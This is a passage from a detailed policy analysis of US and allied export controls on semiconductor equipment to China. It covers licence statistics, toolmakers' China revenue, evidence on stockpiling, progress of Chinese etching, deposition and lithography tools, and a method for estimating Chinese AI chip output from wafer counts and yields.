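| Unexpired licences and their unused value | Old licences can outlast a change of policy | No |
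| Shipments under each licence | Approved goods may never move | Only in testimony and company accounts |

BIS could supply more of this data than it does. Kessler told Congress how few chips had shipped under the H200 licences, so his staff must have had some way of matching shipments to licences. BIS does warn that its central licensing system dates from 2006 and that its staff extract much of the data by hand, with some risk of error.

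No denial rate for chipmaking tools alone appears to be public. The 33% and 62% figures cover all products sold to listed Chinese companies, CSET's 73% covers all products sold to China, and Mast's release covers only AI chips. A chairman with Mast's powers could publish the licence applications for tools in the same way.

If anyone publishes an approval rate for tools alone, it should separate fabs by owner. In 2025 BIS withdrew the standing permission that had let South Korean and Taiwanese companies bring American tools into their fabs in China, so those sales now need licences too. If BIS approves most of those licences, the approval rate for tools going to China will rise without any change in what SMIC can buy.

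## Reading tool sales and trade figures

Many of the foreign tools that reach Chinese fabs need no American licence, so BIS's licence records leave them out. Toolmakers' revenue includes these sales, and it counts purchases rather than planned shipments. But toolmakers rarely break down their revenue from China by fab, and the total combines sales to Chinese companies with sales to the South Korean and Taiwanese companies that run fabs there.

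### China's share of toolmakers' revenue

Over 11 months, the House Select Committee on the CCP collected sales data from the five leading toolmakers for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The data give more detail about individual buyers than any company's accounts do. The committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates, which keeps currency swings out of the trend, but it did not align fiscal years that end in different months. It assumed that the companies' data were accurate and did not look for illegal sales. Much of the evidence is unpublished, so outsiders can't check the totals.

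China spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, or 39% of their revenue. This was 66% more than in 2022, which implies spending of about $23 billion that year, or 25% of revenue. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the 2024 spending.

| Period | Toolmaker | China's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | All five | 25% | All revenue |
| 2023 | ASML | 29% | Probably machine sales |
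| 2023 | Lam Research | 26% | All revenue |
| 2024 | Tokyo Electron | 44% | All revenue |
| 2024 | Lam Research | 42% | All revenue |
| 2024 | KLA | 40% or more (estimate) | All revenue |
| 2024 | Applied Materials | 36% | All revenue |
| 2024 | ASML | 36% | All revenue |
| 2024 | ASML | 41% | Machine sales |
| 2024 | All five | 39% | All revenue |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | ASML | 24% | All revenue |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | ASML | 27% | Machine sales |
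| Jul–Sep 2025 | ASML | 42% | Machine sales |
| 2025 | ASML | 33% | Machine sales |
| 2026 | ASML | About 20% (company forecast) | All revenue |

The 2024 shares of revenue from China for Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials and ASML come from the committee's report, as summarised in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Lam's share can be calculated from the same report. One group of Chinese customers accounted for 25% of Lam's worldwide revenue and 59% of its Chinese revenue in 2024, so China accounted for 25/59, or 42%, of its worldwide revenue. KLA's share can be estimated by subtracting ASML and Lam from the totals, which leaves three companies that together earned about 40% of their revenue in China. Applied Materials was below that level, and Tokyo Electron, which was above it, is smaller than Applied Materials, so KLA was probably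 at 40% or higher.

China's share of ASML's sales is sometimes given as a share of all revenue and sometimes as a share of system sales, which exclude servicing and upgrades. Taipei Times (2025) describes the 42% for the third quarter of 2025 as a share of ASML's overall business, while ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* describes it as a share of system sales. For 2024, Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* puts China at 41% of system sales, compared with 36% of all revenue. Comparing that 41% with the 20% forecast for 2026 would overstate the fall. By number of lithography machines sold, China's 2024 share was higher still, at 59%, because China can't buy EUV machines and so buys cheaper models.

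Single quarters are a poor guide on any basis. China's share went from 27% to 42% between the second and third quarters of 2025.

SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, counts sales by all toolmakers, including Chinese ones. It put China's spending on chipmaking equipment at $28.3 billion in 2022 and $49.6 billion in 2024, when worldwide spending was $117.1 billion. China's spending rose 75%, while the five foreign companies' sales there rose 66%, so its purchases from other toolmakers probably grew faster. The comparison is rough because the committee's figures include servicing and SEMI's don't.

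### Why sales rose after the controls began

The usual explanation for surges in Chinese purchases of chipmaking tools is fear of further export controls. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog Fueled Surge* (2026) reports that China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when Dutch licensing of newer immersion machines began. Chinese companies then turned to machines they could still buy legally. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, their orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newly restricted NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. China bought 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26% in 2022.

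Some toolmakers gave another explanation, which the committee put in a footnote. They said they had shipped orders that Chinese customers placed in 2021 and 2022 to make up for customers outside China cutting their spending in 2023. Many of those orders would have predated the October 2022 controls. In October 2025, ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, also dismissed concerns about stockpiling, according to Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge*. The toolmakers' explanation is compatible with stockpiling, because a toolmaker with cancelled orders elsewhere can deliver early to a fab that wants its machines before an expected ban.

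Neither account explains China's purchases of dry lithography machines very well. Dry machines print coarser features than immersion machines, and the controls mostly left them alone, so Chinese fabs had less reason to stockpile them. Yet the share of ASML's dry machines going to China rose from 36% in 2022 to 64% in 2024. Growth in mature-node fabs is the likelier cause. The House Select Committee on the CCP provides indirect support for this, having found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown little since the controls began, while its share of the market for mature chips was rising.

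Differences between American and allied rules affected which companies made the sales. The committee counted sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, or a Treasury list that limits investment. Of these, only the Entity List restricts exports, so the totals include sales that never needed a licence.

| Sales to companies already restricted at the time | 2024 | Change since 2022 |
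|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together | $786 million | Down 56% |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion | ASML and Tokyo Electron together: more than tripled |
| ASML | $2.98 billion | |

The committee was right to conclude that Washington had held back American firms while Dutch and Japanese ones kept selling, but the American firms did not lose all this business, because many found other customers in China. By February 2025 more Chinese companies were on the lists. If sales to these companies in earlier years are included, two of the American toolmakers earned 20% of their 2024 revenue from restricted companies, almost the same as the 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron.

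The pattern is clearest at Lam. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies restricted later, by February 2025, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that newer companies were standing in for listed ones. But grouping companies by their later listing may exaggerate the pattern. BIS tends to list companies that are expanding quickly, and these will have bought more tools in the year before their listing whether or not they were substitutes. Early data for 2025 suggested that ASML and Tokyo Electron were selling less to restricted companies than in 2024, but more than in 2022.

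The report also contains the closest thing to a public licensing record for tools. One unnamed toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110, denied 22, returned 32 and had not decided the other 32. A second company's 66 applications ended in 39 approvals, 5 denials and 13 returns, with 9 pending. In both cases BIS denied or returned about a third of the applications it had processed, which matches the 33% for all goods sold to listed Chinese companies. The match could be a coincidence, since these figures cover only two sellers and one buyer.

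### Telling a stockpile from lasting demand

The difference matters to a forecaster because machines in storage can keep Chinese fabs expanding after a ban, and sales that came from hoarding will fall even without a ban.

The most direct way to check for stockpiling is to compare the tools delivered with the fab capacity opened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mature fab needs five immersion scanners for every 10,000 wafers it processes a month. Chinese companies import 120 scanners in two years and open fabs that can process 160,000 wafers a month. Those fabs need 80 scanners. The other 40 may be in storage or waiting for buildings due to open next year. If imports then drop sharply while new fabs keep opening on schedule, the companies had stockpiled scanners and are now using them.

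Estimates of the actual stockpile are weak. HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026) reports that Chinese companies bought about $13 billion of DUV scanners in 2024 and 2025 and have stockpiled more than 300. IO+ gave the same number for ASML DUV machines thought to be running in Chinese fabs. ASML sold China nearly 250 lithography machines in 2024 alone, so China could plausibly own 300, but the figure is not evidence that they are idle.

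Parts and service revenue can help show whether machines are in use, because a machine in storage needs no spare parts. The most useful figure is service revenue from China divided by the number of machines there. Worldwide totals include too much else. ASML's service and upgrade sales rose 26% in 2025 to €8.2 billion, but upgrades to EUV machines, which China doesn't have, were among the main causes. Even the figure for China can mislead where the rules restrict servicing. The House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed ASML's applications for American licences covering its Chinese repair subsidiaries and two fab companies, SwaySure and SiEn, and found that BIS had approved none of them. Low service revenue from such a customer could mean that its machines are idle or that they are running without their maker's help.

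Customs data add timing and detail. Most countries record chipmaking machines under heading 8486 of the international tariff code, with parts separate from complete machines, and publish monthly values by country. A new fab needs lithography, etching, deposition and inspection tools in rough proportion, so when imports of all of them rise together, new fabs are the likely reason. If imports of Dutch lithography tools jump in the months before a rule and the rest barely move, buyers are probably stockpiling. Dividing value by quantity gives an average price, which helps to separate immersion machines from cheaper dry ones.

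Customs data classify tools by the country where they were made, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies also build tools in places such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel. A fall in Chinese imports from the United States and a matching rise from Malaysia could therefore result from one American company moving its production. The data also leave out tools that Chinese fabs buy from Chinese makers, and most servicing.

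ASML's later sales are some evidence that much of the demand was real. In 2024 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected China to provide "a bit over 25%" of machine sales in 2025, but the share was 33%. In October 2025 he predicted that sales to China would fall significantly in 2026 (Free Malaysia Today, *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026*, 2025). By July 2026 ASML expected more from China than it had earlier in the year, mainly from Chinese makers of logic chips (Eastmoney, *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%*, 2026). Fouquet also expects fab construction to support Chinese demand in 2027 and beyond (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). Buyers with a stockpile to use up would have cut their orders more than this. But a chief executive has reason to sound confident about a large market, and the threat of the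 MATCH Act may have led buyers to place some 2026 orders early.

### A falling share with three possible causes

China's share of ASML's revenue is forecast to fall from 36% in 2024 to 20% in 2026. The drop could come from stricter rules, from Chinese fabs switching to Chinese machines, or from faster growth in ASML's sales to the rest of the world.

Converting the shares into euros tests the last possibility. ASML's revenue in 2024 was €28.3 billion, of which about €10.2 billion came from China and €18.1 billion from other countries. *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高* (行舟, 2026) reports that the company expects total revenue of €44–45 billion for 2026. At the midpoint of that range, a 20% share for China would be €8.9 billion, and other countries would account for €35.6 billion.

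Now suppose that sales to China had stayed at €10.2 billion while the rest grew as expected:

10.2 / (10.2 + 35.6) = 22%

Growth elsewhere therefore accounts for about 14 of the 16 points. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, attributes ASML's record sales to the AI boom. The company expects its EUV business, which is closed to China, to grow by more than 45% this year. China's share of ASML's revenue would nearly halve, but sales to China would be down only about 13%.

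That leaves a fall of €1.3 billion for the other two causes. Substitution can explain very little of it, because Chinese toolmakers' 0.2% share of the world lithography market in 2025 was worth well under €100 million. Fouquet also says in Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) that Chinese lithography makers have made no significant progress. He is not a neutral judge of his competitors, but their market share supports his claim.

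Stricter rules are a more likely explanation for the fall, though Chinese fabs may also have been installing machines they had bought early. ASML's sales to China by model and customer would distinguish these causes. If the rules were responsible, the fall should be concentrated in licensed models and restricted fabs, and begin when a rule took effect or a licence expired. Fabs drawing on a stockpile would also buy fewer of the models they could still get freely.

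Sales by Lam Research and Tokyo Electron would need a different check, because Chinese companies already compete with them in etching and deposition. If either company's sales to China fell, Chinese toolmakers' sales of the same type of tool would help explain why. A rise of about the same size, while Chinese fabs kept adding capacity, would suggest that the fabs had switched to Chinese tools. If Chinese toolmakers' sales were flat and fab construction had slowed, the fabs were probably buying fewer tools overall.

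## Assessing China's replacement tools

When Chinese fabs buy fewer foreign tools, the Chinese alternatives may have become good enough, or the government may have told the fabs to buy them. A forecaster cannot tell which from sales figures alone, and also has to know what the fabs do with the tools. Reports on that range from promises made at trade fairs to accounts of machines that have processed chips for years.

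### A ladder of evidence

A new tool usually passes through five stages on its way into production.

| Rung | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The maker says it has built or will build the tool | The tool may not exist |
| Prototype | A machine does its basic job in a laboratory | It may be too slow or inaccurate for a fab |
| On trial | A chipmaker runs test wafers through it | The chipmaker may send it back for redesign |
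| Qualified | A fab approves it for a particular step at a particular node | The maker may be unable to build enough of them or keep them running |
| In volume use | Chips for sale pass through it, and the fab orders more | It may do only the easier steps |

A tool can be on different rungs for different chips. Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that SMIC was testing etching tools from Naura, China's largest toolmaker, on a 7 nm line. Naura had recently deployed etchers successfully at 14 nm, so its etchers were at least qualified there and on trial at 7 nm.

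"Mass production" can refer to making the tools or to making chips with them. A company that builds five identical scanners for customers may say it is mass-producing scanners before any fab has sold a chip made on one.

Publicity can also greatly exaggerate toolmakers' progress. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), which is critical of US controls, a city official promised a surprise from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker, in a viral video before an October 2025 trade fair in Shenzhen. Rumours spread that the news would be about EUV, but SiCarrier presented software for designing circuit boards. The company says that most of China's advanced fabs are using or testing its tools, but the article treats its claims about its size, revenue and customers as unverified.

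### Measuring the domestic share

JW Insights, a Chinese research firm, found that Chinese-made tools reached 35% of those installed at Chinese fabs in 2025. The firm put the Chinese share of spending on new tools at only about 23%, according to *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026).

The 35% probably describes tools installed during the year, although it supposedly covers every tool in the fabs. It is up from 25% a year earlier, and a stock of tools rarely changes that fast. Even if half of all new tools were Chinese, the fabs would have had to expand their stock by two-thirds in 2025 to raise the share by ten percentage points, and China's spending on tools was flat that year. If the 35% does cover only new tools, the average Chinese tool cost about 55% as much as the average foreign one, which would explain the gap between the two figures.

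Other estimates of spending are close to JW Insights' 23%. The research firm Yole Group puts the Chinese share at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, and forecasts 39% for 2030, according to *욜그룹 “중국 장비 국산화율, 2030년 40% 육박”…CXMT·YMTC 증설이 견인* (박, 2026). For tools that process wafers, the research firm MIR found that the share rose from 10% to 21% from 2021 to 2025, according to *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速* (芯智讯, 2026).

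Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market is much lower than their domestic share, because they sell mostly at home. Dohmen and Feldgoise put it at 12.6% for polishing tools, 10.2% for etching and cleaning, and 9.8% for deposition in 2025. China bought about 37% of the world's chipmaking equipment that year. If Chinese toolmakers had sold nothing abroad, and China had bought the same mix of tools as everyone else, those figures would imply domestic shares of about 34%, 28% and 26%. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) puts all three above 30%, which is reasonably close for figures compiled independently.

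An article in Tom's Hardware on toolmakers' 2025 results gives Chinese companies about 18% of the lithography market in China, which is inconsistent with other estimates. Yole Group puts their share below 5%, mostly from packaging machines. Their share of the world market for wafer lithography machines, the most important kind, is 0.2%, which implies that their share of those machines in China is even lower than Yole's figure. The 18% may come from counting each small packaging machine as equal to a scanner.

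The table uses MIR's shares for etching and cleaning and Yole Group's for the rest. Where the table gives no node, there is no reliable public evidence of how fine a process the tools serve.

| Tool | Main Chinese makers | Share of Chinese spending, 2025 | Highest rung reached | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | AMEC, Naura | 37% | Volume use in advanced memory; deployed at 14 nm for logic | Logic at 7 nm and below |
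| Deposition | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | Over 30% | Volume use | Atomic layer deposition |
| Polishing | Hwatsing | Over 30% | Volume use | Applied Materials still leads |
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | 30% | Volume use | Japanese makers remain strong |
| Inspection and measurement | Skyverse, Jingce | About 12% | Volume use | High-end tools |
| Ion implantation | Kingstone, CETC | About 12% | Volume use | Most purchases still foreign |
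| Coating and developing | Kingsemi | About 12% | Volume use | The photoresist itself |
| Immersion DUV | Aishengna, Yuliangsheng, SMEE | Close to zero | On trial at 28 nm | Accuracy, speed and reliability |
| EUV | A project coordinated by Huawei | Zero | Prototype | Optics and almost everything after the light source |

### Etching, deposition and the other steps

Chinese toolmakers have progressed furthest in etching, and they have built their skill by supplying memory fabs. NAND makers gain capacity by stacking more layers, which requires very deep, straight holes but not the finest lithography. Naura supplies etching tools for memory chips with more than 300 layers. AMEC, its smaller rival, sells etchers in volume to YMTC and CXMT. American Affairs counted more than 5,000 AMEC etching chambers in customers' fabs at the end of 2024, and Naura has claimed 3,000. (A chamber is the vessel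 in which a tool processes a wafer, and one tool may have several.) AMEC also advertises etching for logic at "5 nm and beyond", but this is weak evidence until a fab confirms it.

Claims about whole production lines deserve the same caution. American Affairs says that YMTC already has an advanced NAND line that uses only Chinese tools and that its third fab will reportedly do the same. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC is aiming for 70% Chinese tools and that its advanced NAND still depends on foreign equipment. Li's newer, more modest account is easier to believe, because a company that could already run entirely on Chinese tools would have little reason to aim for 70%. Both accounts could be right if the all-Chinese line is a small test line.

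Chinese toolmakers are weaker in one critical kind of deposition than in deposition overall. CSET's study of 2019–2024 found that Naura grew from 1% to 10% of the world market for physical vapour deposition, which coats a wafer with atoms knocked off a solid target. Piotech led a similar rise in chemical vapour deposition, which forms the film from gases. But Chinese companies held less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and is critical to the most advanced chips.

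Estimates of self-sufficiency in cleaning tools depend on what the category includes. MIR's 30% covers cleaning tools, while analysts cited by Daily Sabah estimate about 50% for cleaning and photoresist removal together. Photoresist removal is a small market, with the dry kind worth about $300 million a year. The state-backed Chinese investor Beijing E-Town bought the leading supplier, the American-based company Mattson, in 2016, and CSET counts Mattson's sales as Chinese.

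Chinese makers gained 2.8 percentage points of the world market for ion implantation tools in 2025, their largest gain in any category, after losing share over the five years to 2024. One good year from a low base is weak evidence of a trend, though their shares of the markets for inspection tools and coating machines started similarly low and have changed less.

Chinese tools' reliance on foreign parts is the hardest thing to assess from outside. Washington's plans to control subsystems imply that officials think Chinese toolmakers still need foreign pumps, valves and power supplies, but market shares do not show this dependence. The 37% share for etching measures how much Chinese companies sell. Without a reliable published parts list, forecasters cannot infer from it how much those companies could keep making after a cutoff.

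Materials raise a similar problem. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion lithography needs. A fab with a Chinese scanner and a Chinese coating machine could still stop production if it couldn't get foreign photoresist.

### Immersion scanners on trial

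SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, had long been China's main hope in lithography. It aimed to finish an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips in late 2022, and American Affairs reports that the first reached SMIC in summer 2025, about three years late. In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* still described SMEE's SSA/800-10W as unconfirmed in production. Beijing has since divided the work. SMEE keeps older kinds of lithography, a spin-off called AMIES makes packaging machines, and newer companies linked to SiCarrier have taken over the immersion work.

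On 27 July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, named the company as Aishengna. Aishengna was founded in 2023, has no website, and took in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, which had begun testing a prototype in 2025. Its planned customers are SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong.

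The accounts differ on how far along the machines are. The Information's sources expected deliveries during 2026, while Reuters' source said the scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported a day later that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Either way, the evidence supports rating the machines no higher than "on trial". JP Morgan analysts objected that a handful of scanners provides little evidence about yield, alignment, speed and reliability "over thousands of wafer runs".

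Even if Aishengna meets both targets, Chinese fabs will have only 25 of its scanners by the end of 2027, about a twelfth of the number of ASML DUV machines they are thought to be running now. SMIC may also not rush to approve them for its finest work because, according to American Affairs, it has probably bought enough ASML machines for the critical layers of its 7 nm chips.

State-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. But the average order was only about 2 million yuan ($290,000), far too little for an immersion scanner, so most of the orders must have been for parts or much simpler machines.

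It is also unclear how much of the scanner is Chinese-made. Chinese companies reportedly supply the laser, the twin stages that move the wafers, and precision gratings, and are working on the projection optics. American Affairs warns that the published percentages of Chinese content depend on the definition used, and that outsiders can't verify them.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. Five machines on trial are not commercial scale, so the July news does not yet undermine that forecast, although ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the news as an embarrassment for it. If SMIC or Hua Hong qualifies the scanner at 28 nm and orders more by 2028, the mid-2030s will look too late for mature chips. James puts the first viable Chinese scanner for 7 nm in 2038. That may also prove too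 cautious, but nobody has publicly shown a Chinese scanner on trial at 7 nm.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* reproduces the story's opening, which says that former ASML engineers completed the machine in early 2025 and that it fills nearly an entire factory floor. According to TechSpot, Huawei coordinates the state institutes and private companies involved. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

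The machine reportedly generates EUV light by firing lasers at molten tin, as ASML's does, but it has not made working chips, so it is still a prototype. Some accounts overstate its progress. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* says that the device "can produce advanced semiconductors", which is its purpose but not something it has done. American Affairs is more cautious than Reuters and says that industry observers have seen no independent proof that the machine even generates EUV light.

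The builders used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. Parts of a DUV scanner that do not depend on the wavelength can be useful in an EUV machine, including the stages, wafer-handling robots and systems that suppress vibration. The optics cannot be reused, because EUV needs mirrors instead of lenses. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* identifies making optics as good as those Zeiss supplies to ASML as a major obstacle. A working process also requires photoresist suited to EUV, nearly flawless masks (the EUV version of a reticle), and electron-beam machines to write the masks. The leading makers of mask writers are NuFlare, a Japanese company, and an Austrian company owned by Intel. No Chinese supplier is known to have an equivalent proven in production.

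American Affairs also describes an optimistic scenario in which a prototype went to SiCarrier for integration in early 2025 and Huawei's network makes small volumes of chips below 5 nm in 2027. It labels this scenario speculative. In July 2026 Reuters still described the prototype as years from production. A forecast that assumes Chinese EUV chips before 2030 depends on a machine that still has three stages of development to complete.

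### The half-domestic rule and state money

Officials have told chipmakers that want to build or expand fabs that their procurement tenders must show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese. The government has not published the requirement, which three people described to Reuters in December 2025. Officials typically reject applications that fall short, but they make allowances where supplies are limited and for advanced production lines, which need tools that Chinese companies can't yet provide. One of the three people said authorities would prefer much more than 50% and eventually want 100%.

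American Affairs independently describes similar unofficial guidance, aimed mainly at mature chips, and suspects that it is unwritten. It expects fabs that receive more subsidies to face more pressure. The requirement is probably real, since the two accounts agree, but fabs can easily get around an unwritten rule that has exceptions.

The rule's effect also depends on whether officials count half of a fab's tools by number or by value. At the price ratio estimated above, a fab whose tools were half Chinese by number would spend about 36% of its tool budget on them. Yole Group's forecast that Chinese tools will take 39% of spending in 2030 is therefore consistent with most fabs just meeting the rule by number. If officials count by value, either the forecast is too low or they will grant many exceptions.

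The rule makes market share a weaker sign of quality, because a fab may now buy a Chinese tool it would not otherwise have chosen. Repeat orders for lines exempt from the rule, such as SMIC's 7 nm line, are better evidence of quality.

State money also supports these companies. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, began a third phase in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($49 billion). That is about what China spends on chipmaking equipment in a year, but the fund serves the whole chip industry and pays out over many years. It has paid out slowly, partly because earlier corruption scandals made officials cautious. Its known investments in toolmaking include 450 million yuan for Piotech. A newer fund under the main planning ministry may raise up to 1 trillion yuan to invest in several technologies over 15 to 20 years. Aishengna has 7 billion yuan of registered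 capital from two state-owned shareholders.

The companies have grown quickly on this mixture of orders and subsidies. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) ranks Naura fifth in the world by sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022. TechInsights' ranking for the same year puts KLA fifth, so the two rankings must use different ways of counting sales. Growth has not brought much profit. In *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, Hsiao (2026) found that nine of ten listed toolmakers raised revenue by 13.9–49.1% in the first half of 2026, while most of their gross margins did not improve. The two largest increases in profit came mostly from items unrelated to selling tools.

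### Whether controls speed up substitution

American Affairs argues that the controls have backfired. The argument depends on three premises: that Chinese fabs turned to local tools because they could no longer count on foreign ones, that the resulting orders pay for toolmakers to learn, and that toolmakers will eventually learn to make even the most difficult tools.

There is good evidence that Chinese fabs changed their minds about domestic tools. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC and its peers used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the restrictions left them no choice. After YMTC lost access to American tools and servicing in 2022, AMEC and Naura took over much of the work. Naura also developed replacements for worn chucks, the parts that hold wafers in place, in Lam Research machines that Lam could no longer service.

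The Chinese government wanted its own chipmaking tools long before the controls. It announced its Made in China 2025 programme in 2015, E-Town bought Mattson a year later, and SMEE must have begun work on a scanner due in 2022 well before the October 2022 rules. For years this policy built up toolmakers, but leading fabs did not rely on them. CSET stresses that the policy came first but also concludes that the controls almost certainly increased demand for Chinese tools. Its clearest example is polishing tools, where China's share of the world market rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. China was buying a larger share of the world's tools by then, which explains some of the rise but not nearly all of it.

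Fear of losing foreign supply explains less of what has happened since. The half-domestic rule makes fabs buy Chinese tools even where American, Japanese and European ones are still available. Five large Japanese toolmakers sold 12% less in China in the year to March 2026, while the three big American toolmakers' sales there were rising early that year. If fabs were still buying Chinese tools mainly because they feared being cut off, the American companies should have lost sales first.

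Orders plausibly pay for toolmakers' learning in etching and deposition. A toolmaker needs a working fab to find out why its machine drifts after ten thousand wafers, and the memory makers gave AMEC and Naura that chance. Naura filed 779 patents in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020 or 2021, though patents are a better measure of effort than of results.

However, weak margins leave less money for research, and much of the learning may be duplicated. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* quotes Wang Zhiyue of the Chinese equipment makers' association as saying that dozens of firms now make key tools for every process, with no major differences between them. State capital covers some of the cost, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress the orders paid for.

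The last premise is the weakest. Experience with etching does not teach a company to polish lenses, and Chinese lithography tools still have only 0.2% of the world market after years of priority funding. Even in i-line lithography, an old technology for mature chips, SMEE had reached only 4%. A critic of the controls could answer that Chinese fabs could still buy foreign i-line machines freely, so they had no reason to help SMEE improve. That is fair, but the immersion scanner now on trial does not fit the pattern either, because Aishengna had state capital and experienced teams before it had any production orders to learn from. The controls may have made Beijing more determined to pay for the scanner, but that is a different mechanism from the one the argument describes.

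ASML sides with the critics. 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that the company calls the MATCH Act a bad idea and argues that a forced cutoff would speed up Chinese toolmaking. ASML has an interest in opposing the act because about a fifth of its sales are in China, and the ban on EUV sales only partly supports its argument. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, which gave it a strong reason to build one, and after seven years it has a prototype. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

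Supporters of the controls draw the opposite conclusion. They see China's lack of a scanner fit for volume production as the reason to act now, while a ban would still hurt. California Insider quotes one supporter who considers it "of paramount importance" to keep the restriction that the first Trump administration began. Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who introduced the MATCH Act, says the bill would close loopholes that Chinese companies exploit through front companies and third countries.

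The two sides are partly arguing about different dates. Suppose, using made-up years, that without a ban Chinese fabs would keep buying foreign immersion scanners and China would have a competitive one of its own in 2038, while a ban would bring that date forward to 2032. The ban would then speed up substitution, as ASML predicts, but it would also leave Chinese fabs without new scanners until 2032, as its supporters intend. Which effect matters more depends on how much the chips made in those years are worth to each side, and on how long the fabs could keep their existing scanners running.

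American Affairs goes further and claims that relaxing the tool controls is the only way left for Washington to slow Chinese toolmakers. This is doubtful for etching, deposition and cleaning tools, because the half-domestic rule would still reserve much of the market for Chinese toolmakers. Immersion scanners are exempt from that rule in practice, since no fab can buy enough Chinese ones. If the controls on scanners ended, Chinese fabs would probably order more from ASML, and fewer would be willing to buy from Aishengna. But Aishengna's state shareholders could keep paying for development, and in the meantime China's advanced fabs would have the machines they lack.

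## Estimating how many AI chips Chinese fabs can make

China's advanced fabs print their chips on imported immersion scanners, and a short calculation gives the number of AI processors they could produce:

processors per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor

Yield is the share of dies that work. A production estimate based on yield is an upper limit, because each processor also needs memory and packaging capacity. If a fab makes enough dies for 100,000 processors in a month but memory deliveries cover only 50,000, the remaining dies go into stock.

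### Die size and yield

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), its Ascend 910C, the best it had in 2025, contains two dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950, its 2026 model, contains two of about 400 mm². A standard approximation gives the number of dies that fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

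Here d is the wafer's diameter (300 mm) and S is the area of one die. The second term subtracts the dies that the wafer's edge cuts off. The formula gives 80 dies per wafer for the 910C and 143 for the 950.

Large dies also fail more often, since each has more room for a defect. If defects fall at random with density D, the yield for a die of area S is e^(−D×S). Epoch AI assumes that SMIC gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip, which implies about one defect per 380 mm². At that density, 35% of the 950's dies would work, but only 18% of the 910C's. A wafer would supply about 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. Each 950 has about a third less rated computing power, so the smaller die gives about 2.4 times as much computing power per wafer.

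SMIC does not publish its yields. A Korean press report from 2025, reposted on the forum SemiWiki, gave an expected yield of about 30% for SMIC's 5 nm process. This is weak evidence, but it is close to the 35% above. Real yields may be somewhat higher than the formula gives, because a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die.

### Fine lines from coarse light

A single immersion exposure can print lines as close as about 76 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's most advanced process, and found wires only 32.5 nm apart (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*).

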